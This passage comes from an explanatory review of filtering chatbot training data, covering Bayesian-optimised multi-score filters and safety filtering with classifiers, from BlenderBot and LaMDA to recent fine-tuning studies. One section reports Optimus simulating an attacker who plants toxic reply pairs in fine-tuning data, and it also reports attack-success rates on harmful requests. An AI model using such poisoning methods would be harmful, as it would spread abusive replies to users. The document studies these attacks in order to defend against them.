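They took their procedure from Ruder and Plank (2017), in *Learning to select data for transfer learning with Bayesian Optimization*, who had used it to choose training examples for judging the sentiment of product reviews and for analysing grammar. It works in rounds:

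1. The search program proposes seven weights.
2. The filter computes S for every training pair and sorts the pairs.
3. It removes a fixed share from the bottom.
4. A dialogue model trains on the remaining pairs.
5. The researchers' software tests the model on a validation set, conversations kept apart from the training data, and records the result as a number J.
6. The search program takes J into account and proposes new weights.

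These weights can't be trained the way a network usually is, by computing how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result. Most tiny changes to a weight leave the order of the pairs at the cut-off the same, while a few abruptly swap two of them. Trying every combination would take too long, because even with only five possible values for each weight there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and each requires training a model.

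Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials; this study used 100. After each round, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the results so far. For any untried weights, the Gaussian process predicts J and a margin of error, which is wide where no nearby weights have been tried. The method then tries the weights with the greatest expected improvement over the best result so far.

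Suppose the best result so far is 5.0 and higher is better. One set of weights is predicted to give exactly 5.1, so its expected improvement is 0.1. Another set is equally likely to give 4.4 or 5.4. Its average is only 4.9, but a bad result only wastes a trial and counts as zero improvement, so the expected improvement is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The program therefore tries the second set. This rule leads it to explore unfamiliar weights as well as refine those that have worked.

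Shen and colleagues tried two versions of J. One was perplexity on the validation set. The other was a sum of 13 automatic measures that Cai and colleagues had used in their study of difficulty: BLEU, eight measures of word variety, three comparisons of word vectors with the reference reply, and one comparison of word vectors with the context. Because each measure counts equally, the sum gives word variety eight times as much weight as similarity to the context.

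To make the comparison fair, they removed the same share of the data as the entropy filter did, 26% of the training pairs from OpenSubtitles (about 77,700 of 298,780) and 12% from DailyDialog (about 6,600 of 54,889). They did not search for the best cut-off.

### Training against the removed pairs

Training a new model 100 times is slow even on collections of this size, so Shen and colleagues replaced step 4 with a shortcut. They first removed 26% or 12% of the pairs at random and trained one model fully on the rest. In each later round, they adjusted the model only on the pairs where the filter's choice differed from the random one. These were the pairs that the filter restored and an equal number that it newly removed, and the program made one pass over each group.

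For the newly kept pairs, it raised the probability of the reply, as in ordinary training. For the newly removed pairs, it lowered it:

newly kept: θ ← θ + α ∇ log p(reply | context)

newly removed: θ ← θ − α ∇ log p(reply | context)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ∇ gives the direction to change them to make the reply more probable, and α sets the size of the step. If the filter's choice were independent of the random one, each group from DailyDialog would contain about 5,800 pairs. The model would then see 11,600 pairs once, instead of 48,300 pairs many times.

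The idea of lowering the probability of unwanted replies comes from He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. During training, they counted the replies that the model generated and made any that came up too often less probable. On film subtitles, the most frequent reply had made up 20% of the model's output. Its share fell to 3.1% with a limit of 1% during training, and to 0.6% with a limit of 0.1%, close to the 0.47% among real replies. Perplexity rose from 70.8 to 72.4 with the 1% limit and to 75.7 with the 0.1% limit.

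The penalty also had side effects in their experiments. Every sentence ends with a stop marker, so penalising unwanted replies also taught the model to avoid stopping, and it began to produce long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass had to reduce the penalty on that marker to a tenth, and when they removed it the replies became extremely short. They also had to mix in ordinary training to preserve what the model had already learned. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, add that penalising frequent replies misses generic replies that are rare, and encourages rare replies that mean nothing.

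Training against a pair is a stronger intervention than deleting it. If you delete a pair, the model may still learn the reply from other examples. Training against the pair lowers the reply's probability directly, and can keep lowering it indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Shen and colleagues added a penalty to restrain this. They used the shortcut only to find the weights, and trained the final models in the usual way on the filtered data.

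They give little evidence that the shortcut ranks weights as full retraining would. They treat the rise in the sum of measures over the 100 rounds as an indirect sign that the method works. But they describe the rounds as successive updates of the model. If each round starts from the parameters left by the last, later weights also benefit from more training, so the sum could rise because of better weights, longer training or both. Csaky and colleagues had already found that their network predicted validation replies best after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, yet most of their automatic measures kept improving until about 100,000 steps, by which time the network had overfitted, or fitted its training data too closely.

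Later researchers have kept the weighted sum but changed how they search for the weights. *Meta-rater* (2025) applies the idea to pretraining data for large language models. It draws many sets of weights at random, trains a separate small model on the data each set selects, and records how well each model predicts a validation set. From these results it estimates which weights would do best. No trial starts from a model trained in another. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) has language models grade documents on 11 scales, then applies principal component analysis, which turns overlapping scores into uncorrelated ones. This would help with scores like specificity and fluency, which partly measure the same thing in opposite directions.

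### Results

Shen and colleagues tested two recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and two small Transformers with two layers each. One of the recurrent networks and one of the Transformers also had a latent variable, a random element that lets a model produce different replies to the same context.

For the human evaluation, three professional annotators compared replies to 100 contexts from each collection, considering whether each reply was on topic, consistent with the context, fluent and informative. The majority decided each case. The table gives distinct-2 and perplexity first for the unfiltered model, then for the model trained on data filtered with the sum of 13 measures as the objective.

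| Data and network | Filtered preferred | Unfiltered preferred | Tie | Distinct-2 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenSubtitles** | | | | | |
| Recurrent | 43% | 15% | 42% | 0.54 → 0.62 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
| Recurrent, latent variable | 48% | 7% | 45% | 0.28 → 0.34 | 37.8 → 38.3 |
| Transformer | 52% | 8% | 40% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 49.0 → 46.1 |
| Transformer, latent variable | 47% | 10% | 43% | 0.95 → 1.06 | 26.7 → 29.8 |
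| **DailyDialog** | | | | | |
| Recurrent | 43% | 11% | 46% | 6.10 → 6.18 | 33.4 → 33.7 |
| Recurrent, latent variable | 51% | 9% | 40% | 10.53 → 10.57 | 29.4 → 29.4 |
| Transformer | 45% | 12% | 43% | 4.62 → 5.07 | 31.1 → 31.0 |
| Transformer, latent variable | 56% | 8% | 36% | 1.37 → 1.45 | 30.0 → 30.1 |

The judges preferred the filtered model in 43–56% of cases and the unfiltered one in 7–15%. Even the weakest result, 43 to 15, would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the judges had no preference. The judges agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The improvement appears in all eight comparisons, so it doesn't depend on one type of network or one collection.

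Replies also became more diverse, with distinct-2 rising for every model and distinct-1 for seven of the eight. For every network, the gains were proportionally larger on OpenSubtitles than on DailyDialog. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenSubtitles contains more bad pairs to remove, whereas people had selected the DailyDialog conversations by hand.

The largest gain was in the plain Transformer's distinct-1 on subtitles, which rose from a very poor 0.05% to 0.17%. If its replies to the 29,940 test contexts averaged ten words, it used about 150 different words before filtering and 500 after. Individual replies also improved. After the exchange "Where were you?" and "On the toilet", the unfiltered model replies "I'm not going to get it" and the filtered one "I was just trying to get you". To "I have a terrible headache", the unfiltered model replies "I'm sorry, Sir" and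 the filtered one "I'm sorry to hear that". Some replies remain odd after filtering, such as a request to "book a book" in answer to "may I help you?".

Shen and colleagues also list some training pairs with their scores. The reply of eight "No"s gets −1.21, the lowest on the list. "Red roses", in a conversation about a favourite flower for a bouquet, gets 1.67. The filter separates good replies from bad less well in the middle of the range. "There's a spider!", which follows a conversation about how somebody sleeps, gets 0.001, while a sensible answer to "what do you want me to do?" gets only 0.075.

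### One score at a time

To test whether seven scores were better than one, Shen and colleagues filtered the subtitles by each score separately and trained the plain Transformer on each filtered set.

| Filtered by | BLEU | Perplexity | Distinct-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 48.98 | 0.16 |
| Specificity | 0.42 | 51.65 | 0.15 |
| Repetitiveness | 0.61 | 47.24 | 0.34 |
| Relatedness | 0.55 | 47.48 | 0.27 |
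| Continuity | 0.83 | 47.12 | 0.36 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 47.07 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 0.68 | 47.16 | 0.51 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 47.18 | 0.47 |
| All seven | 0.80 | 46.06 | 0.78 |

The combination came first on seven of the twelve reported measures, including perplexity and all three versions of distinct-n. Filtering by continuity alone gave a slightly higher BLEU score, and filtering by repetitiveness alone best prevented repetition within a reply.

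Surprisingly, filtering by specificity alone made BLEU and perplexity worse and did not make the replies more varied, even though the score is designed to detect generic replies. The negative correlations may explain this. A filter that keeps only replies with rare words will keep names, fragments and lines from the wrong scene, and a small network can learn little from them. Specificity may still be useful when combined with fluency and coherence scores, which can reject such lines.

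The other six filters gave similar results, with perplexities between 47.07 and 47.48, although their scores measure very different things and in most cases barely correlate with one another. The consistency filter, which detects contradictions, did about as well as the fluency filter, which ignores the context. Each filter may have removed a different set of bad pairs, with every set equally harmful. But part of the benefit could also come from something the filters share, such as training on less data.

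### How much of the gain comes from the filter?

A model trained on a random 74% of the subtitles would help answer this. Shen and colleagues had such a model as the starting point for their shortcut. They tested it on the validation set at the beginning of the search but left it out of their tables of test results.

Ruder and Plank's results show why a random baseline matters. In one experiment they trained a classifier to tell positive reviews of kitchen products from negative ones, using only reviews of books, DVDs and electronics. Its accuracy was 73.1% with all 6,000 reviews and 77.9% with 1,600 drawn at random, so discarding data at random appeared to help. Random selection also beat the full data for two of the other three kinds of product, though the margins were small and the random runs varied a lot. The best version of the learned selection reached 85.0% for kitchen products. Without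 the random baseline, the learned weights would have seemed to account for the whole gain of about 12 points over the full data, rather than about 7.

This was a different task, and random deletion may not help a dialogue model at all. The specificity filter also removed 26% of the subtitles, but it made the model worse, so shrinking the data is not enough by itself to produce the gains. Still, the published figures don't show how much better filtering with the seven scores works than random deletion.

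In their study of difficulty, Cai and colleagues trained on the same prepared version of DailyDialog, but began with easy pairs and gradually added the rest until the network was training on everything. Human judges preferred the result to ordinary training in 41–52% of cases and preferred ordinary training in 5–14%. For the three types of network that appear in both studies, reordering won 45% of comparisons on average and lost 9%, while filtering won 46% and lost 11%. The judges, their instructions and the network sizes were different, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it shows that replies can improve by about this much without deleting any pairs, at least on a fairly clean collection.

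The automatic results are weaker evidence than they appear. Shen and colleagues report 12 measures for each model, and 11 of them are also in the sum that the search tried to increase. They used separate conversations for the search and the final test, so the gains are not an accident of particular examples. But a search for weights that raise these measures should raise them whether or not they reflect good conversation. Csaky and colleagues found that replies drawn at random from the training data had a higher distinct-1 than either their trained models' replies or the real ones. A program could therefore raise much of the sum without reading the context.

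Perplexity is the only reported measure not included in the sum, and it worsened in six of the eight comparisons. The largest rise was from 26.7 to 29.8, for the Transformer with a latent variable on subtitles. Shen and colleagues describe improvements on almost all measures, which is true of the other 11 but not of perplexity. Higher perplexity does not prove that the replies are worse. As with Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's repeated deletion, some of the rise may come only from the generic replies in the test set.

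When the search instead tried to minimise perplexity, the final models had higher perplexity than those from the search that maximised the sum in all eight comparisons, and higher perplexity than the unfiltered model in seven of them. This is odd, because a search that worked well should have done best on the measure it was optimising. The shortcut may explain this, since the search measured perplexity on a model that had just been trained against some of its data. Weights that gave that model a low perplexity may not do the same for one trained from scratch.

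The comparison with the entropy filter also has a weakness, because Shen and colleagues used the version that deletes a pair if either side has high entropy, not the reply-side version that Csaky and colleagues had recommended. The seven-score filter gave lower perplexity and higher distinct-1 than this two-sided version with every network on both collections. But the entropy filter gave higher BLEU with three of the four networks on DailyDialog. The human judges compared filtered models only with unfiltered ones, so they did not judge which filter is better.

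Duplicates between training and test data are another possible source of error. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23% of the test pairs in a common version of DailyDialog also occurred in its training data, and 34% in a version of OpenSubtitles. The same lessons appear on several of the English-learning websites from which DailyDialog comes, and some films are listed more than once. A model can reproduce the replies in such test pairs from its training data. In one example, a model given "Nice to see you, Patrick" produced a reply addressed to "Bob", a name it could not have inferred from the input. When Wen and colleagues removed the duplicates from the DailyDialog test set, the same model's BLEU fell from about 34 to 8.

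A filter could change such a score just by deleting some of the copies from the training data. Shen and colleagues used other versions of the two collections, where the overlap may be larger or smaller. But their BLEU scores are all below 2.5 out of 100, so their models cannot have reproduced many replies word for word, and memorisation probably explains little of their result.

The human preferences remain the best evidence that small dialogue models gave better replies after training on data filtered in this way. The single-score experiment makes it plausible that several scores work better than one, although it covers only one network and one collection. The benefit of learned weights is less certain, because Shen and colleagues did not test an equally weighted sum of the seven scores. They also do not report the weights the search found, so readers cannot tell which scores received the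 most weight or whether the weights were similar for subtitles and everyday conversation.

### Why better replies are not evidence of less harm

Neither the seven scores nor the two objectives measure whether a reply is offensive or dangerous, and the annotators did not judge it. Shen and colleagues list the pair about a nail in the head as untrustworthy only because the reply is unrelated to the context. An equally violent threat that fit the context better would probably have scored higher.

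The abusive reply from the first section, "I accept that I hate you too", would do well on most of the seven scores. Only one of its seven words is a repeat, so its repetitiveness is 0.14. GPT-2 might even raise its coherence score, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on dialogue, and hostile replies are likely in a collection where people often answer hostility with hostility.

The filter may also remove replies that make a model gentler. One of the low-scoring pairs that Shen and colleagues list from DailyDialog, at −0.44, is "That's all right. I understand" followed by "I'm so sorry". Apologies and polite acknowledgements are short, common and similar to each other, so a filter is likely to treat them as generic. Removing them could have made rude replies more prominent, as in Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's experiment, or the filter could have removed enough hostile nonsense to offset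 this. The published results don't show which happened.

Measuring harm was feasible at the time. He and Glass, whose method the shortcut borrows, wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences such as "you are stupid" and looked for inputs that would lead a model to produce them. An input counted as a success if the model gave every word of the sentence a higher probability than it gave the average word of a real reply. For a model trained on film subtitles, they found such an input for 36.6% of the sentences. They then trained the model not to produce 500 other, similar sentences, and the figure fell to 12.2%. When they added 2,000 paraphrases to the training list, it fell to 6%. The model had become less likely to produce malicious sentences that were not on the training list, though only ones much like those that were.

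A developer could add a safety classifier's output to Shen and colleagues' formula as an eighth score. That alone might change little, because the search chooses weights by their effect on the objective J. If J contains only perplexity or measures of variety and word overlap, and abusive replies do not make those worse, nothing in J favours giving the safety score any weight. If insults made the replies more varied, the search could even give the safety score a weight with the wrong sign. To make the filter reduce harm, the developer would also have to include harm in J, for example by adding the flag rate of the model's replies.

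## Does removing offensive pairs make a model's replies less offensive?

In 2020, Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to filter the Reddit conversations on which BlenderBot is pretrained. New models trained on the remaining conversations gave offensive replies much less often. After a later round of training on polite conversations, the filtered models gave offensive replies at similar rates, but the experiment lacks an important comparison at that stage.

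### Removing pairs or removing people

The pair filter removes a pair if the classifier flags either the reply or the context. The author filter removes all of a person's posts if the classifier flags more than 12% of them. In principle, this can remove abuse that the classifier doesn't flag, as long as it flags enough of the same person's other posts.

The pair filter kept 70% of the Reddit data and the author filter kept 30%. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model with 400 million parameters from scratch on each filtered version and on the full data. Repeating this with their main model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, would have cost too much. In the table, the flag rate and the share of replies containing a word from a list of offensive words come from Reddit contexts. Perplexity and F1 come from ConvAI2.

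| Pretraining data | Further training | Flag rate | Listed words | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 15.9% | 4.3% | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Author filter | none | 11.1% | 1.8% | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Pair filter | none | 5.8% | 1.1% | 17.2 | 0.154 |
| Unfiltered | polite conversations | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Author filter | polite conversations | 6.4% | 1.0% | 12.8 | 0.184 |
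| Pair filter | polite conversations | 6.8% | 0.9% | 13.1 | 0.185 |

Out of 2,000 replies, the classifier flagged 318 from the unfiltered model, 222 from the author-filtered one and 116 from the pair-filtered one. Differences this large are not due to chance. The word list, a cruder test, puts the models in the same order, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on the classifier alone.

Shen and colleagues' results left open how much of their gain random deletion would have produced. That is less of a concern here because random deletion leaves the share of offensive replies in the data unchanged, so a model that imitates the data should be about as offensive as before. The author filter also deleted more than twice as much data as the pair filter but lowered the flag rate by less than half as much.

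Xu and colleagues attribute the author filter's weaker result to the many people who are usually inoffensive but sometimes aren't. The filter deletes all of a person's posts if the classifier flags more than 12% of them. Suppose two people have each written 100 posts, and the classifier flags 13 of the first person's and 12 of the second's. The filter deletes all the first person's posts, including 87 harmless ones, and keeps all the second person's, including the 12 flagged ones. It can therefore remove most of the data and still leave a good deal of abuse. The 12% limit was also low for Reddit, where the classifier flags 16.5% of human replies, which partly explains why 70% of the data disappeared.

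DialoGPT's builders used a phrase list and also removed whole Reddit forums known for offensive content. Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged about a fifth of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit contexts, a larger share than for their own unfiltered small model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about filtering's effect. DialoGPT's flag rate also depended on reply length, falling to 10% when the researchers required at least 20 tokens per reply.

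The pair filter can also discard good replies. It removed 30% of the pairs, although the classifier flagged only 16.5% of human replies. If the filter and the measurement were about equally strict, nearly half of the deleted pairs had an acceptable reply and were removed only because of their context. Some of those replies would have shown the model how to answer an offensive remark well, which matters when a user is hostile.

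The filter also didn't bring the flag rate close to zero, although you might expect that if a model simply reproduced the proportions in its data. Some abuse will have escaped the classifier, and the test contexts were unfiltered. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy from the context, so an insult there can reappear in the reply.

Filtering barely changed the quality of replies on ConvAI2. Perplexity differed by 0.1 and F1 by at most 0.004, even for the model that had lost 70% of its data. Evidently 30% of 1.5 billion pairs is enough to train a network of this size. But ConvAI2's conversations are polite, so these scores don't measure whether filtering made the models worse at sarcasm, arguments or other things people do on Reddit. No human judges compared the filtered models' conversations with the unfiltered model's.

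### What survives polite fine-tuning

A developer would not normally release a model trained only on Reddit. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned both filtered models on BlenderBot's usual crowdsourced conversations, some of which were meant to teach empathy or factual knowledge. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two models' flag rates. The author-filtered model's rate fell from 11.1% to 6.4%, while the pair-filtered model's rose from 5.8% to 6.8%, a change of 20 replies that could be due to chance.

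Xu and colleagues do not report results for the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning, so its row in the table is empty and we can't tell how much of the filter's benefit lasted. If that model's flag rate would have been 12%, the filters halved the rate of the finished chatbot, but if it would have been 7%, filtering 1.5 billion pairs added almost nothing to what a small set of polite conversations could achieve alone.

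Fine-tuning on the same polite conversations lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model's flag rate from 19.3% to 10.0%. If the small unfiltered model had improved in the same proportion, its rate would have fallen to about 8.2%. The filters' benefit after fine-tuning would then be only one or two percentage points, compared with the ten that the pair filter achieved before fine-tuning. This is a guess based on a model nearly seven times as large, and it could easily be off by more than those one or two points.

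Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that filtering the pretraining data is important, because a model that has seen offensive language can remember and use it. Their comparison of filters can't establish this without the missing model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) mentions two studies in which models pretrained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than models pretrained on unfiltered text, after both had received the same safety training.

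Xu and colleagues also didn't test the filtered models on the conversations in which they had crowdworkers provoke their chatbots into saying offensive things, though they tested many other models on them. The flag rates above come from ordinary Reddit contexts, so they don't show how the filtered models would respond to someone trying to provoke them.

### Using both filters

Xu and colleagues point out that one could apply both filters, but they had not tried it. Two years later, several of them studied a related problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). In their setup, a chatbot's users send messages and label them as safe or unsafe. Some users are helpful, but trolls give wrong labels on purpose. The researchers wanted to train a safety classifier on these labels without learning from the trolls.

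The simulation used 200 messages, about ten per user. Half came from helpers and half from trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove either each message whose label disagreed with the prediction or every message from a user with too many disagreements.

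| What they removed | Final classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| All messages from suspicious users | 23% |
| Individual suspicious messages | 19% |
| Both | 12% |
| Exactly the trolls' messages | 8% |

As in the Reddit experiment, removing individual messages worked better than removing users. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone, and came first or joint first against most other kinds of troll. The combination therefore looks promising for dialogue data, where it has not been tried. However, the experiment trained a classifier to label messages, and a model that writes replies may respond differently to filtering.

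Against simulated trolls that sent only abusive messages and labelled them all as safe, every removal method made the classifier worse, raising its error rate from 21% to between 28% and 38%. Abusive replies in training conversations are similar, because the model learns from them as if they were correct. The comparison is limited, though, because Ju and colleagues' filters learned from the same corrupted labels they were supposed to clean, whereas Xu and colleagues' classifier had learned to recognise abuse from separate data.

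Abuse comes disproportionately from some users. In 2022, Meta put a 175-billion-parameter version of its BlenderBot chatbot on a public website. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that around 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to trick the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 23% of the human messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. For the chatbot's messages, the figures were 2.4% and 0.6%. A developer who trains a model to imitate the human side of such logs therefore has much more to filter than one who uses only the chatbot's side. A filter that removes only the worst users would still miss the inappropriate messages in ordinary conversations.

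### Filtering inside a larger system

Google's 137-billion-parameter chatbot LaMDA shows how a developer might use a data filter as one part of a larger system. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) first had crowdworkers talk to the model in 8,000 conversations, some about sensitive subjects and some meant to provoke it. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply broke any of a list of safety rules. Judgements of whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting came from a separate set of 6,400 conversations.

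The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. Given a context, a reply and the name of a quality such as "unsafe", the model predicts the rating a person would give. They took 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pretraining data, filtered them using these predictions, and kept 800,000, or 32%. They then fine-tuned the model to write replies like those they kept. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they did not repeat the pretraining, so the model had already learned from the conversations they rejected.

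Safety improved significantly. Making the model larger had improved the quality of its replies but done little for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because a larger model still imitates the unsafe replies in its pretraining data.

It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the filtered data, because Thoppilan and colleagues report the data filter's results together with those of a second check, made at reply time. The fine-tuned LaMDA generates several candidate replies, discards those whose predicted safety is too low, and ranks the rest by quality. A good enough reply-time check could alone have produced the whole gain in safety. The data filter also selected for both safety and quality, and they do not report how many turns failed on each. LaMDA therefore shows that a safer system can include a data filter, but not that the filter was necessary.

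### Do users prefer the filtered model?

A chatbot could become safer but less enjoyable to use. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* by assigning separate groups of new users to five versions of one model. The researchers worked for Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots.

The first of the five versions was a 6-billion-parameter model trained on novels, some of which contained unsafe language. The researchers made the second by training it further on safer books. Users of the app can rewrite a chatbot's reply, and the researchers next trained one copy of the model on all these rewrites and another on only those that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. The fifth version was the copy trained on all the rewrites, plus a moderation layer that rejected unsafe messages while the chatbot was running.

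To measure safety, they ran a different classifier over 10,000 replies from each version and averaged its estimates of how likely each reply was to be safe. They measured enjoyment by retention, the number of users who came back 30 days after signing up. The table gives the change relative to the first version.

| Version | Safety score | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Novels only | 50.5% | – |
| Plus safer books | 60.0% | +13.7% |
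| Plus filtered rewrites | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Plus all rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Plus all rewrites, with moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Comparing the two versions trained on rewrites comes close to isolating the filter's effect. Both started from the model trained on safer books, which scored 60.0%. Training on filtered rewrites raised the score by 10.2 points, and training on unfiltered ones lowered it by 14.3, a difference of 24.5 points. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' result, on a model 15 times as large and in conversations with actual users.

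But the filtered version kept fewer users. If 1,000 people had returned to the first version, about 1,206 would have returned to the one with filtered rewrites and 1,276 to the one with all the rewrites, so filtering reduced the number of returning users by between 5 and 6%. Adding the moderation layer to the unfiltered version increased the number by about the same proportion. Lu and colleagues conclude that moderation can make users happier up to a point, and they place the best safety score somewhere between 62.2% and 70.2%. The five versions can't fully support that conclusion, because those at either end of the range differ in their training data and in whether they had a moderation layer, so the difference in retention may not come from the difference in safety.

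The difference may not be real. Lu and colleagues do not give the number of users in each group. If 100 people had returned to the first version, the two versions trained on rewrites would differ by seven people, which could easily be chance, but a difference of 700 people if 10,000 had returned could not. The filtered version also learned from fewer rewrites, and the researchers suggest that learning from rewrites affects retention more than safety does.

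Chai Research, which employs the researchers, also has a commercial interest in the question. It benefits when users return, and it has to justify its moderation to users and the public, so a finding that light moderation increases retention suits it. The researchers do report the unfavourable comparison, however. Retention is also a narrow measure of a good chatbot. People may return to an entertainment app because it says things other chatbots refuse to say.

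### Fine-tuning larger models in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues' basic result still holds for large language models. Removing some of the harmful conversations from a model's fine-tuning data usually makes its replies less harmful. Recent experiments also compare the filtered model with one trained on clean data, which shows how much of the damage the filter fails to prevent.

The most direct comparison is in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), which mixed toxic pairs into the crowdsourced conversations of Persona-Chat to make two training sets. In one, 30% of the 40,000 pairs had offensive replies. In the other, 10% of the 22,000 pairs had subtler faults: the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a prejudice, or ignored a sign that the user might be at risk. *Optimus* fine-tuned three models on these mixtures: a small BlenderBot, the language model BART, and Llama 2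 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed the pairs that a filter flagged. One filter flagged a pair if Llama 2 Chat answered "no" when prompted about whether it was safe to continue the conversation. Another was OpenAI's moderation tool. The table gives flag rates on 1,000 toxic contexts, averaged over three training runs.

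| Toxic pairs | Base model | Clean data | Unfiltered | Llama 2 filter | OpenAI filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| Offensive | BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Offensive | Llama 2 Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 28.2% | 38.0% |
| Subtler | BlenderBot | 13.1% | 69.9% | 42.6% | 60.2% |
| Subtler | BART | 10.0% | 79.8% | 52.1% | 75.3% |
| Subtler | Llama 2 Chat | 13.1% | 59.6% | 44.1% | 53.0% |

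Filtering lowered the flag rate in every case, but never to the level seen with clean data. With offensive pairs, the Llama 2 filter undid between half and four-fifths of the increase the toxic pairs caused. With the subtler pairs, it undid between a third and a half, and the OpenAI filter sometimes hardly helped. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute the remaining increase to toxic pairs that the filters missed. They also show that replacing the flagged replies works better than deleting the pairs. They say that filtering did little harm to reply quality but give no figures.

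These flag rates are higher than an ordinary developer would see. The researchers were simulating an attacker who plants toxic pairs, so they used high proportions of such pairs, and they tested the models on toxic contexts like those in the planted data. In harmless contexts, even the unfiltered models gave almost no toxic replies. But the researchers' classifier missed about 40% of toxic examples when they tested it, so the true rates in toxic contexts may be higher than those in the table.

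Much smaller amounts of harmful data also have an effect. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless conversations, both with and without a set of fewer than 100 unsafe examples. They repeated this with three such sets. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing. An answer counted only if GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave it the worst of five scores. The models trained without the unsafe examples had a lower rate in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 24 percentage points.

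A perfect filter would remove every unsafe example. To test real filters, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and trained the models again. The average attack success rate over the nine comparisons was 49.6% without filtering and 40.1% with clean data. Removing the 30 examples picked by WildGuard, a safety classifier, lowered the rate only to 48.9%. Removing the 30 picked by LESS, which estimates how strongly each example pushes the model towards unsafe answers, lowered it to 40.7%, almost as low as with clean data.

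The gap between the two methods is weak evidence of a real difference, because the published percentages are consistent with only 10 to 30 test requests, each answered five times. With some methods, removing 30 examples even appeared to make a model much less safe. In one case the rate rose from 60% to 74%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The comparison between clean and unsafe data is more reliable because the difference was in the same direction all nine times. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which unsafe examples also raised the attack success rate. Removing the 100 examples ranked as most unsafe before retraining made the models safer.

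Jiao and colleagues' models were still often harmful even with perfect filtering. Llama 3.1, the largest of them, answered 56% of the harmful requests in one test after fine-tuning on only harmless conversations. Filtering the fine-tuning data can stop harmful conversations from making a model worse, but it can't remove what the model learned earlier. The amount of harm that filtering can prevent also depends on the model. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and answers, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5, so filtering could help Qwen2.5 far more.

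## What does a safety filter miss, and what does it remove by mistake?

A safety filter misses some unsafe pairs, which stay in the training data, and removes some harmless ones by mistake. How often each error happens depends on the tool that labels the pairs and on how strictly the developer sets it. The filter also wrongly removes some people's language more often than others', which may limit who the finished model can talk with.

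### Word lists, classifiers and language models

A word list flags any text that contains a listed word. It is fast and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores what the word means in the sentence. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two word lists over samples of web pages. One list comes from hate speech research, and its five most frequent matches included "married to".

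A trained classifier learns from examples people have labelled, then scores each new text from 0 to 1. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models. Perspective API scores a text without the conversation around it and reads only the first 501 characters. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, so researchers will need a replacement.

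A language model can also act as the judge. The Llama 2 filter from *Optimus*, a "refusal-based" classifier, compares the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers about whether a conversation is safe to continue. If a is the log-probability of "no" and b that of "yes", then

P(no) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = −0.5 and b = −1.5, P(no) is 0.73, above the 0.5 threshold at which the filter flags a pair. Other developers have fine-tuned language models specifically for this job, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. These guard models take a written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the definition of harm by rewriting the policy.

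### Setting the cut-off

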